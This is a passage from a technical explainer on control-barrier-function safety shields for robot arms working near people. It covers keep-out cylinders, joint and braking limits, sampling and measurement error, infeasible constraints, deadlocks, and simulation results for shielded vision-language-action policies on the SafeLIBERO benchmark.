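Here F is the contact force and F_max is the largest force allowed in that situation. The margin is negative when the force exceeds the limit. Unlike h, the margin cannot be calculated in advance from the joint angles. Predicting F requires a model of the arm's inertia, its controller, the contact surface and human tissue, and any guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. Pagliarani and colleagues restrict the formula to blunt impact and sustained contact, and say that clamping, sharp tools and heat need further criteria.

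Adding a force barrier to the CBF-QP makes the proof harder. Zhang and colleagues, who describe shields that limit contact force, explain that the equations of motion change abruptly when an arm goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding. A single smooth barrier function often stops being valid at that change.

### When a joint limit protects a person

Joint-limit barriers mainly protect the machine. In *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions*, for example, the margin at each end of an actuator's travel is mechanical. An arm can still strike someone when every joint is in the middle of its range.

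A joint limit does protect people if it stops two parts of the arm from closing on a hand. Doosan Robotics warns that a person's limbs can get jammed between the first two links of its arms. Universal Robots' *Joint Limits* describes a restriction on wrist positions, enabled by default, that prevents the tool flange and lower arm from clamping a hand or finger.

The barrier is still h = q_max − q, but the designer chooses q_max based on the size of a hand instead of the machine's mechanical range. If two links are each 10 centimetres thick, they must be at an angle of about 40 degrees to leave a gap of about 10 centimetres at a point 30 centimetres from the elbow. The gap is smaller nearer the elbow, so a joint limit cannot remove every place where a finger could be caught.

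Joint limits can also keep the arm from trapping a person against a wall or a machine. The manual for the ABB CRB 15000 arm recommends restricting both the tool's position and the joint positions to prevent "constrained collisions", with an allowance for stopping distance. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, notes that monitoring the tool may not be enough and that individual joints may need to be monitored too. These limits help only if somebody has identified where a person could be trapped. OSHA's *Robotics* lists a case in which the back of an industrial robot pinned a worker against a steel safety pole.

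### A keep-out cylinder around a moving person

A keep-out cylinder of radius r around a person brings them into the mathematics. Its barrier is h = ‖p − c‖² − r², where p is the tool point's horizontal position and c the person's. Both positions change with time. If v is the tool's velocity and w the person's, differentiating gives

ḣ = 2(p − c)·(v − w)

Let d be the distance ‖p − c‖, and n = (p − c)/d the direction from the person to the tool. Inserting ḣ into the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −γh and dividing by 2d gives

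n·v ≥ n·w − γ(d² − r²) / 2d

The left side is the speed at which the tool moves away from the person's current position. The term n·w is the speed at which the person approaches the tool, which is zero if the person stands still.

In this example, a cylinder has a radius of 0.5 metres, the tool is 0.7 metres from its axis and the gain is 2 per second. The person walks straight towards the tool at 1.6 metres per second, a speed used in safety standards.

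1. The barrier value is h = 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24.
2. The last term in the condition is 2 × 0.24 / 1.4 = 0.34 metres per second.
3. The condition requires n·v ≥ 1.6 − 0.34 = 1.26.

The tool must therefore retreat at 1.26 metres per second or faster. If the shield treats the person as still, n·w disappears and the condition becomes n·v ≥ −0.34. The shield would then let the tool approach the person at 0.34 metres per second. The same formula gives the limits at other distances:

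| Tool's distance from the person's axis (m) | Approach allowed if the shield treats the person as still (m/s) | Retreat required if the shield includes the person's 1.6 m/s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.60 |

If the policy keeps driving the tool at the person and the shield's condition omits the person's velocity, the tool enters the keep-out cylinder after about 0.11 seconds. The shield then makes the tool retreat, but the tool doesn't retreat as fast as the person walks until it is about 14 centimetres from the cylinder's axis, close enough to touch most people's bodies. Updating the person's position continuously does not correct this, because the condition still omits their velocity.

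A higher gain delays the retreat. With a gain of 10 and a distance of 0.7 metres, the tool could still approach at 0.11 metres per second. At the cylinder's surface, h is zero, so the tool must retreat at the full 1.6 metres per second whatever the gain.

In *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) introduced environmental control barrier functions for changing surroundings. *Robust Dynamic Control Barrier Function Based Trajectory Planning for Mobile Manipulator* (2024) also includes an explicit term for the obstacle's velocity. In *A Control Architecture for Safe Trajectory Generation in Human–Robot Collaborative Settings*, Palmieri, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) consider people near an arm and calculate how fast the distance between a point on the robot and a point on the person changes from the relative velocity of the two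 points.

The shield needs a value for w. Ferraguti and colleagues estimate the velocities and accelerations of body parts from two depth cameras, and stop the robot if both cameras lose the person for several consecutive time steps. They enclose the body in 12 capsules because a single cylinder represents it poorly. A cylinder of radius 0.5 metres would also leave out the hand of someone reaching forward.

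A shield does not need to measure a person's velocity if it is designed for the worst case. *Observer-Based Environment Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safety-critical Control with Dynamic Obstacles* (2024) requires the barrier condition to be satisfiable for every allowed rate of change in the surroundings. If a person may walk at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction, the tool in the example would have to back away from anyone within 1.74 metres, including someone standing still. Many arms could then do little work with a person nearby.

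The keep-out condition can also forbid something harmless. A stationary tool violates it within 1.74 metres of the approaching person, although someone who walks into a stationary, empty gripper may not be hurt. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that under speed and separation monitoring, the robot instead stops before a person can reach it. An arm that retreats from one person might strike a second person behind it, for whom the shield has no barrier.

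Slowing down along the planned path would not satisfy the condition in the example either, because it can at most bring the robot to a stop. Palmieri and colleagues let the robot leave its path as well as slow down, but they limit how fast it may deviate. When the robot reaches that limit, their program relaxes the safety constraint.

### Where a fixed region is enough

Joint sensors alone are enough to enforce a fixed cylinder, so the limit works in any lighting and with any number of people in the room. An inspector can mark the circle on the floor, command the arm towards the cylinder's wall from several directions and measure where it stops. If the barriers cover the whole arm and whatever it holds, a bystander only needs to know where the circle is, even if nobody can predict what the policy will do inside it.

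That is enough if something else keeps people outside and the layout also allows for dropped or thrown loads. A fence can keep people out, and so can a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when somebody crosses it, if it is far enough away for the arm to stop in time. The cylinder can then save floor space. If the shield is reliable enough to serve as a safety function, keeping an arm with a one-metre reach inside a cylinder of radius 0.6 metres could let the fence stand 40 centimetres closer.

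A fixed limit can also help people who reach inside. DGUV describes using monitored space limits to exclude the head and neck from the robot's work area. A ceiling barrier below head height does this without tracking anyone, though it fails if the person bends down. In a task such as handing someone a cup, the person's hand has to enter the cylinder, and the hand's safety then depends on limiting speed, force and the cup's motion.

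## How motor limits, sampling, measurement error and conflicting constraints weaken the proof

Even in an empty room, the proof holds only for an idealised arm, because no real arm meets all of the theorem's premises. Control engineers have a fix for each unmet premise, but the fixes slow the arm, reduce its working space or give up part of the guarantee.

### Motors produce torque, not speed

Motor torque accelerates a joint, so the joint's speed takes time to change. The joint-limit barrier h = q_max − q has the derivative −q̇, which depends only on the joint's current velocity. A torque command doesn't appear in the condition ḣ ≥ −γh, so the shield can't use that condition to choose a safe torque.

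The *relative degree* of a barrier h is the number of times one must differentiate h before the command appears. Morton and Pavone list position limits, collision avoidance and singularity avoidance for arms as having relative degree one under speed control and two under torque control. The basic barrier condition works only for relative degree one.

The usual repair is a higher-order barrier, which uses the same idea twice. The designer defines a new function

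h₂ = ḣ + γh

and requires ḣ₂ ≥ −γ₂h₂, where γ₂ is another gain. The torque does appear in ḣ₂. If h₂ starts at or above zero, the original proof shows that it stays there. But h₂ ≥ 0 means the same as ḣ ≥ −γh, so h stays at or above zero too. For the joint limit, the new condition caps acceleration:

q̈ ≤ γγ₂(q_max − q) − (γ + γ₂)q̇

If a joint has 0.10 radians left before its limit and both gains are 5 per second, its acceleration is capped at 2.5 − 10q̇ radians per second squared. At 0.5 radians per second, the fastest speed the simple barrier allows here, the joint must decelerate by at least 2.5 radians per second squared. At 0.3 radians per second, it must still decelerate by at least 0.5 radians per second squared, although the simple barrier would allow that speed. At 1 radian per second, h₂ is negative and the proof doesn't apply. The safe set therefore consists of combinations of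 position and speed, and it excludes some fast states that the original safe set included.

### How braking limits the gain

The higher-order barrier still assumes that the motors can produce whatever deceleration it requires. Let d be the tool's distance from a flat wall, and suppose the tool approaches as fast as the barrier allows, so that

ḋ = −γd

Its speed is v = γd. Differentiating once more shows that its deceleration is γv, which is largest when slowing begins. An arm with top speed v_max and greatest deceleration a_max can follow this curve only if

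γ ≤ a_max / v_max

For a tool that moves at up to 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the gain can be at most 5 per second. The table shows what happens at other gains if the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared whenever the barrier requires more.

| Gain γ (per second) | Distance from the wall where slowing begins (cm) | Braking the barrier requires (m/s²) | Where the tool stops |
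|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2 | Inside |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | Inside |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | At the wall |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 cm outside |
| 25 | 4 | 25 | 6 cm outside |

The last row shows the plain position clamp at 25 commands per second, which corresponds in the proof to a barrier with a gain of 25. At gains between 5 and 10, the tool temporarily violates the barrier condition but still stops inside the limit. This result no longer follows from the theorem, because one of the theorem's premises has failed.

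Keeping the gain low enough for the motors makes the arm start slowing earlier than it would otherwise need to. At the highest permitted gain, slowing begins at a distance of v²/a_max, twice what an arm braking at full strength throughout would need. The linear barrier brakes hard at first and then more and more gently, so the arm uses 20 centimetres where 10 would be enough.

### Viability bounds for joints

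For single joints, one can calculate the bound that uses all the available braking. A state is *viable* if the joint can avoid breaking its limits at every later time. A joint moving towards q_max with greatest deceleration a_max is viable if

q̇ ≤ √(2a_max(q_max − q))

The speed limits that Franka Robotics publishes for its joints have the same square-root shape. With 0.10 radians left and a deceleration of 10 radians per second squared available, the joint may move at 1.41 radians per second. A linear barrier with a gain of 5 allows only 0.5 radians per second. *Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators* (Del Prete, 2018) uses viability to limit the acceleration a controller may command at each update, so that a permitted motion always remains possible.

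A simpler rule checks only that the joint's next position will be within its range. Zanolli and Del Prete (2023), in *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, explain why this fails. Suppose a joint moves at 1 radian per second and the controller updates every 10 milliseconds. With 0.01 radians left, the rule lets the joint keep its speed because it will arrive exactly at the limit. At the next update, the rule requires a deceleration of 200 radians per second squared, but the motor can deliver only 10, so no acceleration satisfies both the position limit and the motor limit. The joint needed to start braking with 0.05 radians left.

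The calculation becomes harder for a whole arm, because the torque that one joint needs depends on how the others are moving. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) prove in *VBOC* that if a state is viable, the same posture at a lower speed is viable too, provided the motors can hold the arm still against gravity in every posture. The proof replays the safe motion more slowly. The torques this takes lie between those of the original motion and those that hold the arm still, and the motors can supply both. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) inserts Del Prete's joint bounds into the arm's equations of motion to obtain limits on torque.

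These bounds usually treat a_max as constant, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *VRA* that it varies with speed on real motors. At high speed, the current needed for hard braking uses up the available supply voltage, so a fast joint brakes weakly at first and more strongly as it slows. A bound that assumes constant braking is therefore most optimistic at high speed, when the joint needs the most distance to stop.

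In one test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a wheel-legged robot made two-legged jumps while a program enforced position limits on some of its leg joints. When the bounds used a 50-millisecond time step, the constant-braking method became unstable and failed, but the version that calculated braking from voltage completed the motion. An arm that stays well below its top joint speeds is less exposed to this problem. The researchers also state that their method gives no safety guarantee of its own, and it needs calibrated values for each motor and joint.

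### Commands held between updates

The theorem assumes that the shield corrects the command continuously. A real shield calculates a command, and the arm follows it until the next one arrives. Suppose the shield runs 20 times per second and the tool is exactly at the wall of a cylinder of radius 0.80 metres. The policy commands 0.5 metres per second sideways. The wall condition limits only outward speed, so the command passes. In the next 50 milliseconds the tool travels 2.5 centimetres in a straight line while the wall curves away from that line. It ends at

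√(0.80² + 0.025²) = 0.8004 metres

from the axis, which is 0.4 millimetres outside.

If the policy keeps commanding sideways motion, the error builds up over several updates. Outside the wall, the barrier requires some inward motion, and the tool settles where this balances the outward drift. This point is about v²Δt/(2Rγ) outside the wall, where Δt is the time between updates. For a gain γ of 2 per second, the distance is 4 millimetres. At 1,000 updates per second, it is less than a tenth of a millimetre. A one-centimetre margin would cover either case, so the geometric error is minor for a slow arm in a fixed cylinder.

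A more careful repair is to predict where the robot will be at the next update and apply the barrier to the prediction:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(present state), with α between 0 and 1.

A cylinder is convex, so a tool that moves in a straight line between two points inside it stays inside. However, a straight line between two points outside a keep-out cylinder can cut through its edge. With a keep-out radius of 0.5 metres, the cut in this example would be less than 0.2 millimetres deep.

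Cao and Tang (2026), in *Toward Interaction Dynamics*, give a theorem of this kind for the joint limits of a torque-controlled arm in contact with people. Their filter predicts each joint's next position from its present position and speed, the commanded torque and an estimate of the force that a person applies. It then picks the torque closest to the nominal one that satisfies the condition above for every joint. The theorem states that the joints are within their limits at every update, provided that:

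- the joints start inside their limits, which the designer has tightened by a margin ε;
- the prediction is exact, or the filter allows for the largest possible error;
- torques that satisfy all the conditions exist at every update, and the filter applies them.

The proof is by induction. If h is at least zero now, the condition makes it at least zero at the next update, and so at every later one. The result covers the time between updates only if ε is larger than any excursion there.

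The proof makes a strong assumption that suitable torques exist. With α = 1, the condition requires only that the next position be inside the range, which is the rule that failed in the example above. The ratio of α to the time step plays the same role as the barrier gain, so at 1,000 updates per second an α of 0.005 corresponds to a gain of 5. With a much larger α, the arm can satisfy the condition at every update until the motors can no longer stop the joint in time.

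Cao and Tang calculate the margin needed to allow for unmodelled forces. With an update every millisecond, an unexpected torque of 10 newton-metres shifts the predicted position by about 0.00005 radians. The shift grows with the square of the time step, so at 20 updates per second the same torque would need a margin of about 0.125 radians, or 7 degrees, at each end of the joint's range.

Cao and Tang's experiments do not test this theorem. They simulated a Franka arm and ran a real UR5e arm, mainly to measure how well the controller holds its position under a load. Their joint-limit results are for a different rule, which pushes joints away from their limits and shifts the target but does not have the theorem's guarantee. They advise anyone who wants to claim certified joint-limit safety on hardware to record at every update whether the filter met its conditions.

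Zanolli and Del Prete cover the time between updates as well. Their method checks the whole path of a joint until the next command, and it allows for an unknown disturbance of up to w in the joint's acceleration. The viable speed becomes

q̇ ≤ √(2(a_max − w)(q_max − q))

If w is a third of a_max, the largest value considered, this bound is 18 per cent lower than the bound without a disturbance. The test used a simulated six-joint Baxter arm that updated every 50 milliseconds, with the target for one joint half a radian beyond its limit and the worst disturbance acting throughout. The one-step rule and the viability method without the allowance both broke the position and speed limits, although the viability method overshot the position limit by less. The method with the allowance kept to both limits, but the joint's acceleration oscillated more as the joint neared its position limit. A person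 holding the arm might feel these oscillations. The method handles each joint separately, so it provides no guarantee for a cylinder in space.

### Errors in position and in the model

A shield can only apply the barrier to the state it has measured. Joint sensors are precise, but the tool's calculated position also depends on the link lengths, the base's mounting and the tool's shape. Estimates of a person's position come from cameras and can be wrong by much more.

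If the error in the tool's estimated position is constant and at most ε, the designer can reduce the cylinder's radius by ε. The estimated position then stays inside the smaller cylinder, and the true position stays inside the original one. This reasoning fails when the error varies, for example when the estimate drifts, because the estimate and the tool move at different velocities.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build the error bound into the barrier condition. For the cylinder wall, with estimated horizontal position p̂ and tool velocity v, their condition works out as

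2p̂·v + 2ε‖v‖ ≤ γ(R² − ‖p̂‖² − 2Rε)

The term on the right allows for the tool being closer to the wall than estimated. The term 2ε‖v‖ allows for an error in direction. If the shield's estimate of the tool's position is wrong, the outward direction it computes is also slightly wrong, and this matters more when the commanded speed is high.

In the earlier worked example, the tool was 0.70 metres from the axis of a cylinder of radius 0.80 metres and the gain was 2 per second. If the sideways speed stays at 0.2 metres per second, the condition gives these limits:

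| Bound on position error ε | Permitted outward speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 |
| 5 mm | 0.201 |
| 5 cm | 0.084 |
| 10 cm | None; the tool must move inward |

A calibrated arm therefore loses little speed, while an arm whose shield relies on a poor camera estimate loses most of its speed ten centimetres from the wall. The term with ‖v‖ also turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which solvers can still handle quickly.

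Dean and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, then used it on a real one that estimated its state with a stereo camera. The theorem holds only if, at every point in the safe set, some command satisfies the tightened condition. Rober, Jia and How (2026) write in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that an ordinary barrier function does not guarantee this, and that a suitable one becomes harder to find as the error grows.

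One alternative is to look for a command that is safe from every position the robot might be in. Rober and colleagues found this too cautious when it is unclear which way to go round an obstacle. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, no single way round is safe for both. Their compromise uses the worst possible position for the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the command, and the estimated position for the part that does. After solving the program, the shield can check whether the resulting command is safe for every possible position.

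The formula implies that this check succeeds only if the command satisfies the compromise condition with a margin. A shield that makes the smallest sufficient correction leaves no margin, so if the outward direction is at all uncertain, the check fails for the condition that caused the correction. The check can therefore mainly confirm commands that were acceptable before any correction.

Rober and colleagues also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation, though this learned version has no formal guarantee. In a test with drifting position estimates, a real four-legged robot got through a field of obstacles when its shield used the network, but collided when using a standard barrier function.

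All of these methods assume a known bound on the error. An engineer can measure this bound for joint sensors. But if a network locates people in camera images, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of another learned system, and a bound that held in testing may not hold for someone in unusual clothing or half hidden behind a machine.

Errors in measured joint angles and speeds also reduce the available braking capacity. Zanolli and Del Prete show how to convert these errors into the disturbance w when a conventional controller multiplies each one by a gain. Their Baxter simulation used gains of 1,000 for position and about 63 for speed, so errors of 0.001 radians and 0.01 radians per second could together disturb the acceleration by 1.6 radians per second squared. That is 16 per cent of the capacity of a joint that can brake at 10 radians per second squared.

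### When no command satisfies every condition

In the earlier example of a person walking towards the tool, the keep-out barrier required the tool to retreat at 1.26 metres per second. If the arm can retreat at only 1 metre per second, no available command satisfies the condition, and the problem is called infeasible. A faster arm would solve that case, but no speed would be enough if two people approached the tool from opposite sides under the same conditions, because it would have to move at 1.26 metres per second in both directions at once.

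Zanolli and Del Prete criticise control barrier functions for failing to deal with such conflicts. The theorem avoids them by assuming that a suitable command always exists, which the designer must show. Morton and Pavone acknowledge that large numbers of barriers sometimes conflict, particularly if the program also limits the commands. They add that including joint speed limits removes the guarantee of forward invariance, though the result often still works in practice.

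A single barrier can cause the same problem. Shaw Cortez and colleagues examine an earlier torque shield whose barrier, like theirs, subtracts the arm's kinetic energy. If a person pushes the arm outside its region, h becomes negative and the shield must raise it at a certain rate. The rate a given torque can produce is proportional to the arm's speed, so a slower arm needs more force. If h is −0.1 joules and the gain is 2 per second, the required rate is 0.2 watts. This takes an extra 20 newtons at one centimetre per second and 200 newtons at one millimetre per second, and no force is enough when the arm is at rest. Shaw Cortez and colleagues warn that such a controller could be dangerous to the person pushing. Outside the region, their own controller applies a spring-like restoring force that doesn't grow as the arm slows.

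A shield's safety therefore depends partly on what it does when its optimization problem has no solution. One shield for a VLA model then passes the policy's command through unchanged, which leaves the arm unprotected while the conflict lasts. Three other responses are common.

**Slack variables.** The program may break a condition by an amount t at a high cost. Morton and Pavone write this as

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² + ρt, subject to ḣ ≥ −γh − t.

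The program now always has a solution as long as the command limits are compatible with each other. If t never exceeds some value δ, h never falls below −δ/γ. For a barrier that measures distance, a slack of 0.1 metres per second and a gain of 2 could put the tool 5 centimetres outside the safe set. But the program sets no upper limit on t. In the example of the person walking, the arm retreats at 1 metre per second, the person gains on it at 0.6 metres per second, and the 20-centimetre gap to the keep-out cylinder closes in a third of a second. Morton and Pavone say that this approach enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it.

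The form of the penalty on the slack t also affects when the program uses it. If the penalty is ρt and ρ is large enough, the program uses slack only when the constraints can't be met without it. If the penalty is proportional to t², the program uses a little slack whenever the barrier changes a command, because a very small violation adds almost nothing to the penalty. Cao and Tang use a squared penalty for their joint limits, but only when the original conditions conflict. They propose recording the slack, since a value of zero shows that the theorem's condition held at that update. The record is informative only if the program tries the strict conditions first.

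In the idealised model, zero speed satisfies every barrier for a fixed cylinder, but a real arm needs distance to stop. Suppose a joint is moving at 1 radian per second, has 0.02 radians left before its limit, and can brake at 10 radians per second squared. If its program becomes infeasible at that point and it brakes fully, it stops 0.03 radians past the limit. Stopping therefore preserves the guarantee only if the shield keeps the arm in states from which it can stop in time, as the viability bounds do. If people are moving, a stopped arm may still be inside someone's keep-out cylinder, but it no longer adds its own speed to a collision.

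Model predictive shielding, described earlier, accepts a command only if the arm could still brake safely afterwards. The backup manoeuvre is computed in advance, so none has to be found in an emergency. A tool moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 10 centimetres, and one more command at 20 updates per second adds 5 centimetres. The shield can therefore allow full speed up to 15 centimetres from the wall, while the linear barrier allows it only up to 20 centimetres.

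For a fixed region, the backup manoeuvre gives the strongest guarantee of the three. The guarantee still depends on the arm braking as predicted, and the shield must simulate the manoeuvre at every update. The shield also rejects some commands that would have been safe with a different manoeuvre. If people can enter the region, the manoeuvre must remain safe wherever they might move before the arm stops, so the problem of predicting them returns. Cosner and colleagues combined precomputed manoeuvres with measurement-robust barriers because they needed a safe set in which a suitable command always exists.

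### Safe but stuck

An arm can satisfy every barrier and still never finish its task, as in the earlier worked example, where the tool nearly stopped at the cylinder wall.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, analyse the problem for a controller that combines a barrier with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The controller must satisfy the barrier condition but may relax the requirement that V decrease. For a robot that moves at its commanded velocity, the two requirements can cancel and stop the robot wherever the direction in which V falls fastest points straight into an obstacle.

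In their example, the goal is at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre three units above it. The function is

V = ½(6x² + y²)

A robot that comes from above can stop on top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5). A small sideways push does not free it, because V weights sideways distance so heavily that the controller brings the robot back to the centre line. Even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

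The robot is trapped if the contour line of V bends more sharply than the obstacle's edge at the stopping point. Here the contour has a radius of curvature of 0.75 and the edge has a radius of 1.5, so the robot is trapped. If V weighted both directions equally, the contour would have a radius of 4.5, and the slightest disturbance would send the robot round the obstacle to its goal.

Reis and colleagues prevent the trap by letting the controller rotate V as the robot nears the boundary, so that the two directions never line up. They prove that this leaves no stopping points on the boundary if the barrier function is convex and the robot's commands can move it in every direction. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) identifies all the stopping points for a much broader class of systems and proposes another modified program.

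Both repairs need a Lyapunov function, and a VLA model doesn't supply one. Its commands come from images, so nobody can calculate beforehand where a barrier will cancel them and stall the arm. The designer can instead add a timer that stops the task when the arm has made no progress for several seconds, or let a planner choose another route. The barrier conditions still apply to the new route, so these measures don't weaken the guarantee.

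An arm that the barrier has stopped near a person can start moving again without warning, unlike one that someone has switched off, because the policy is still commanding motion. Suppose a person stands between the gripper and the cup it is reaching for, and the keep-out cylinder around them holds the tool 0.5 metres from the cylinder's axis. Once the person has stepped back 20 centimetres and stands still, a barrier with a gain of 2 per second allows the tool to approach at up to 0.34 metres per second, and the arm starts moving towards the cup again.

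## Simulation tests with learned policies

The proofs assume that the shield has accurate position data and that some command always satisfies its conditions. Neither assumption is certain to hold when a learned policy works from camera images among ordinary objects, so researchers have to measure how often the shielded arm still hits something.

Researchers mostly run these tests in simulation, where an arm can knock over a glass thousands of times without damaging anything. Because the simulator records the true position of every object, researchers can detect very small displacements. They can also give the shield true positions instead of camera estimates to see how many collisions come from perception errors, or run the same scene from the same random seed with and without the shield.

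A large number of episodes can make a measured collision rate look more precise than it is. Benchmark episodes come from a few dozen scenes, and an arm that hits the obstacle once in a scene is likely to do so again. If 1,600 episodes were independent, the measured rate would typically be off by about one percentage point, but the error is larger when episodes share scenes. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, account for this by averaging the results within each scene and using only the scene averages in their significance tests.

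### How AEGIS turns a picture into a barrier

Much of this work uses SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA* together with a shield called AEGIS. SafeLIBERO adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or directly in the arm's path. This gives 32 scenarios, each with 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The policy, π0.5, controls a simulated Franka arm at 20 commands per second.

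A barrier needs shapes and distances, but a camera supplies pixels. AEGIS makes the conversion in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and outputs the name of the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector draws a box around that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points in space.
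4. The program discards the fifth of the points farthest from the cloud's centre and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points.

A second ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, covers the gripper. The shield places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, and h is the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane separates the two. The shield can move the plane around the gripper as the arm moves, so a badly placed plane does not block harmless motion. The barrier gain is 10 per second, so at a distance of five centimetres the gripper may approach at up to half a metre per second.

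Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that the gripper never touches the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has identified the right object and filtered the points precisely, and that each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. The ellipsoids start apart, and the earlier invariance proof shows that they stay apart, so the gripper and obstacle inside them never touch. Step 4 can break the enclosure assumption, because the points it discards may include a handle or spout that sticks out of the ellipsoid.

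| | Collision-free episodes (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, translation only | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, translation only | 77.9 | 68.1 |
| π0.5, full motion | 17.1 | 57.8 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, full motion | 68.9 | 67.5 |

The shield prevented most collisions, and average task success also rose. Hu and colleagues explain that the unshielded arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the target object. But on the long tasks with full motion, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

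Even with AEGIS, the arm collided in about 500 of the 1,600 full-motion episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception: AEGIS sometimes selected the wrong object, misplaced it or made its ellipsoid too small. Other parts of the arm also hit things because the shield covers only the gripper. Hu and colleagues plot h during a run and point out that it stays positive. This is evidence that the control calculation works, but h measures the distance to the estimated ellipsoid, so it can stay positive while the gripper hits a part of the carton that the ellipsoid leaves out.

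Two other groups have since run the published AEGIS code on SafeLIBERO, with similar results:

| Test of AEGIS | Collisions without shield (%) | Collisions with AEGIS (%) | Task success without shield (%) | Task success with AEGIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, full motion | 82.9 | 31.1 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | 83.4 | 30.8 | 60.0 | 64.9 |
| *VLPSA* | 76.9 | 27.0 | 49.1 | 68.1 |

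The shield's benefit in this benchmark is therefore well established. In the test in the last row, the simulator supplied the obstacle's name, so AEGIS could not select the wrong object, but the arm still collided in 27 per cent of episodes. Although this test also used a faster control rate and a stricter collision check, choosing the wrong object is unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining collisions.

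### The forearm and the object in the gripper

Agarwal and Raghunathan extended AEGIS from one ellipsoid on the arm to five, which cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one condition to the same quadratic program. With perception unchanged, the extension lowered the collision rate on SafeLIBERO from 31.3 to 25.2 per cent. The remaining collisions were also milder. The arm displaced the obstacle by a median of 148 millimetres without a shield and 32.5 millimetres with all five ellipsoids.

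They also gave the shield the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The arm still collided in 21.9 per cent of episodes when the shield covered only the gripper, and in 14.4 per cent when it also covered the wrist and forearm. Better cameras alone would not remove every collision. The shield has no ellipsoid for the elbow or upper arm, and it must predict how the forearm will move when the gripper follows a command. It assumes the smallest joint speeds that produce the gripper's motion, but the simulated arm's controller may use others.

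*VLPSA* covers the whole arm and does without ellipsoids. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks those that depth data show as occupied, and solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

∇²h = f, with f negative everywhere and h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

The solution resembles a membrane pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up from below. It is smooth, positive in free space and zero at every obstacle surface, as a barrier function should be. The shield applies the barrier condition at many points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles slightly to allow for the gaps between those points. When the gripper picks up an object, the shield adds points on the object's surface.

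VLPSA raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1 per cent without a shield to 91.2 per cent, while AEGIS reached 73.0 per cent in the same test. Most of VLPSA's advantage over AEGIS came from protecting the held object. Without the extra points that protect it, VLPSA avoided collisions in 76.7 per cent of episodes.

The rate of *safe success*, meaning that the arm finished its task without a collision, was 52.1 per cent for VLPSA and 54.4 per cent for AEGIS, a difference within the margin of error. In the suite that varies the target object, VLPSA avoided collisions in 94 per cent of episodes but completed the task in only 39 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for the unshielded policy. In some failures, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the shield prevented it from touching.

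*VLPSA* attributes its remaining collisions partly to obstacles that no camera saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator. MuJoCo, the physics program behind these benchmarks, calculates contact with simplified shapes that can be larger than the visible object, so it can register a contact across a visible gap. The paper reports that 89 per cent of the collisions recorded for the unshielded policy were genuine, compared with only 41 per cent of those recorded under VLPSA. The published collision rates count only the genuine collisions.

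SafeLIBERO's original criterion has a similar weakness, because it counts a collision when the obstacle has moved by more than one millimetre in total along the three axes, whatever moved it. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with moving hazards, the simulator recorded contact between arm and hazard in 82 per cent of the unshielded policy's collisions but only 48 per cent of those under their shield. Raw collision counts therefore understate how much these shields help.

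### Hazards that move

AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once, at the start of an episode, so the barrier stays in place even if the object moves. Agarwal and Raghunathan update the ellipsoid's position with optical flow, a method that tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. Every fifth control step, or four times per second, the program measures how far the patches on the hazard have moved and shifts the ellipsoid by the corresponding distance. The program keeps the ellipsoid's original size, orientation and height.

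They tested this in six conditions with 624 episodes each. In one, the hazard stood still. In the others it circled, moved back and forth, or moved up to 30 centimetres and stopped, always at a commanded speed of 5 centimetres per second. The averages were:

| | Collisions (%) | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a shield | 65.62 | 62.93 | 29.35 |
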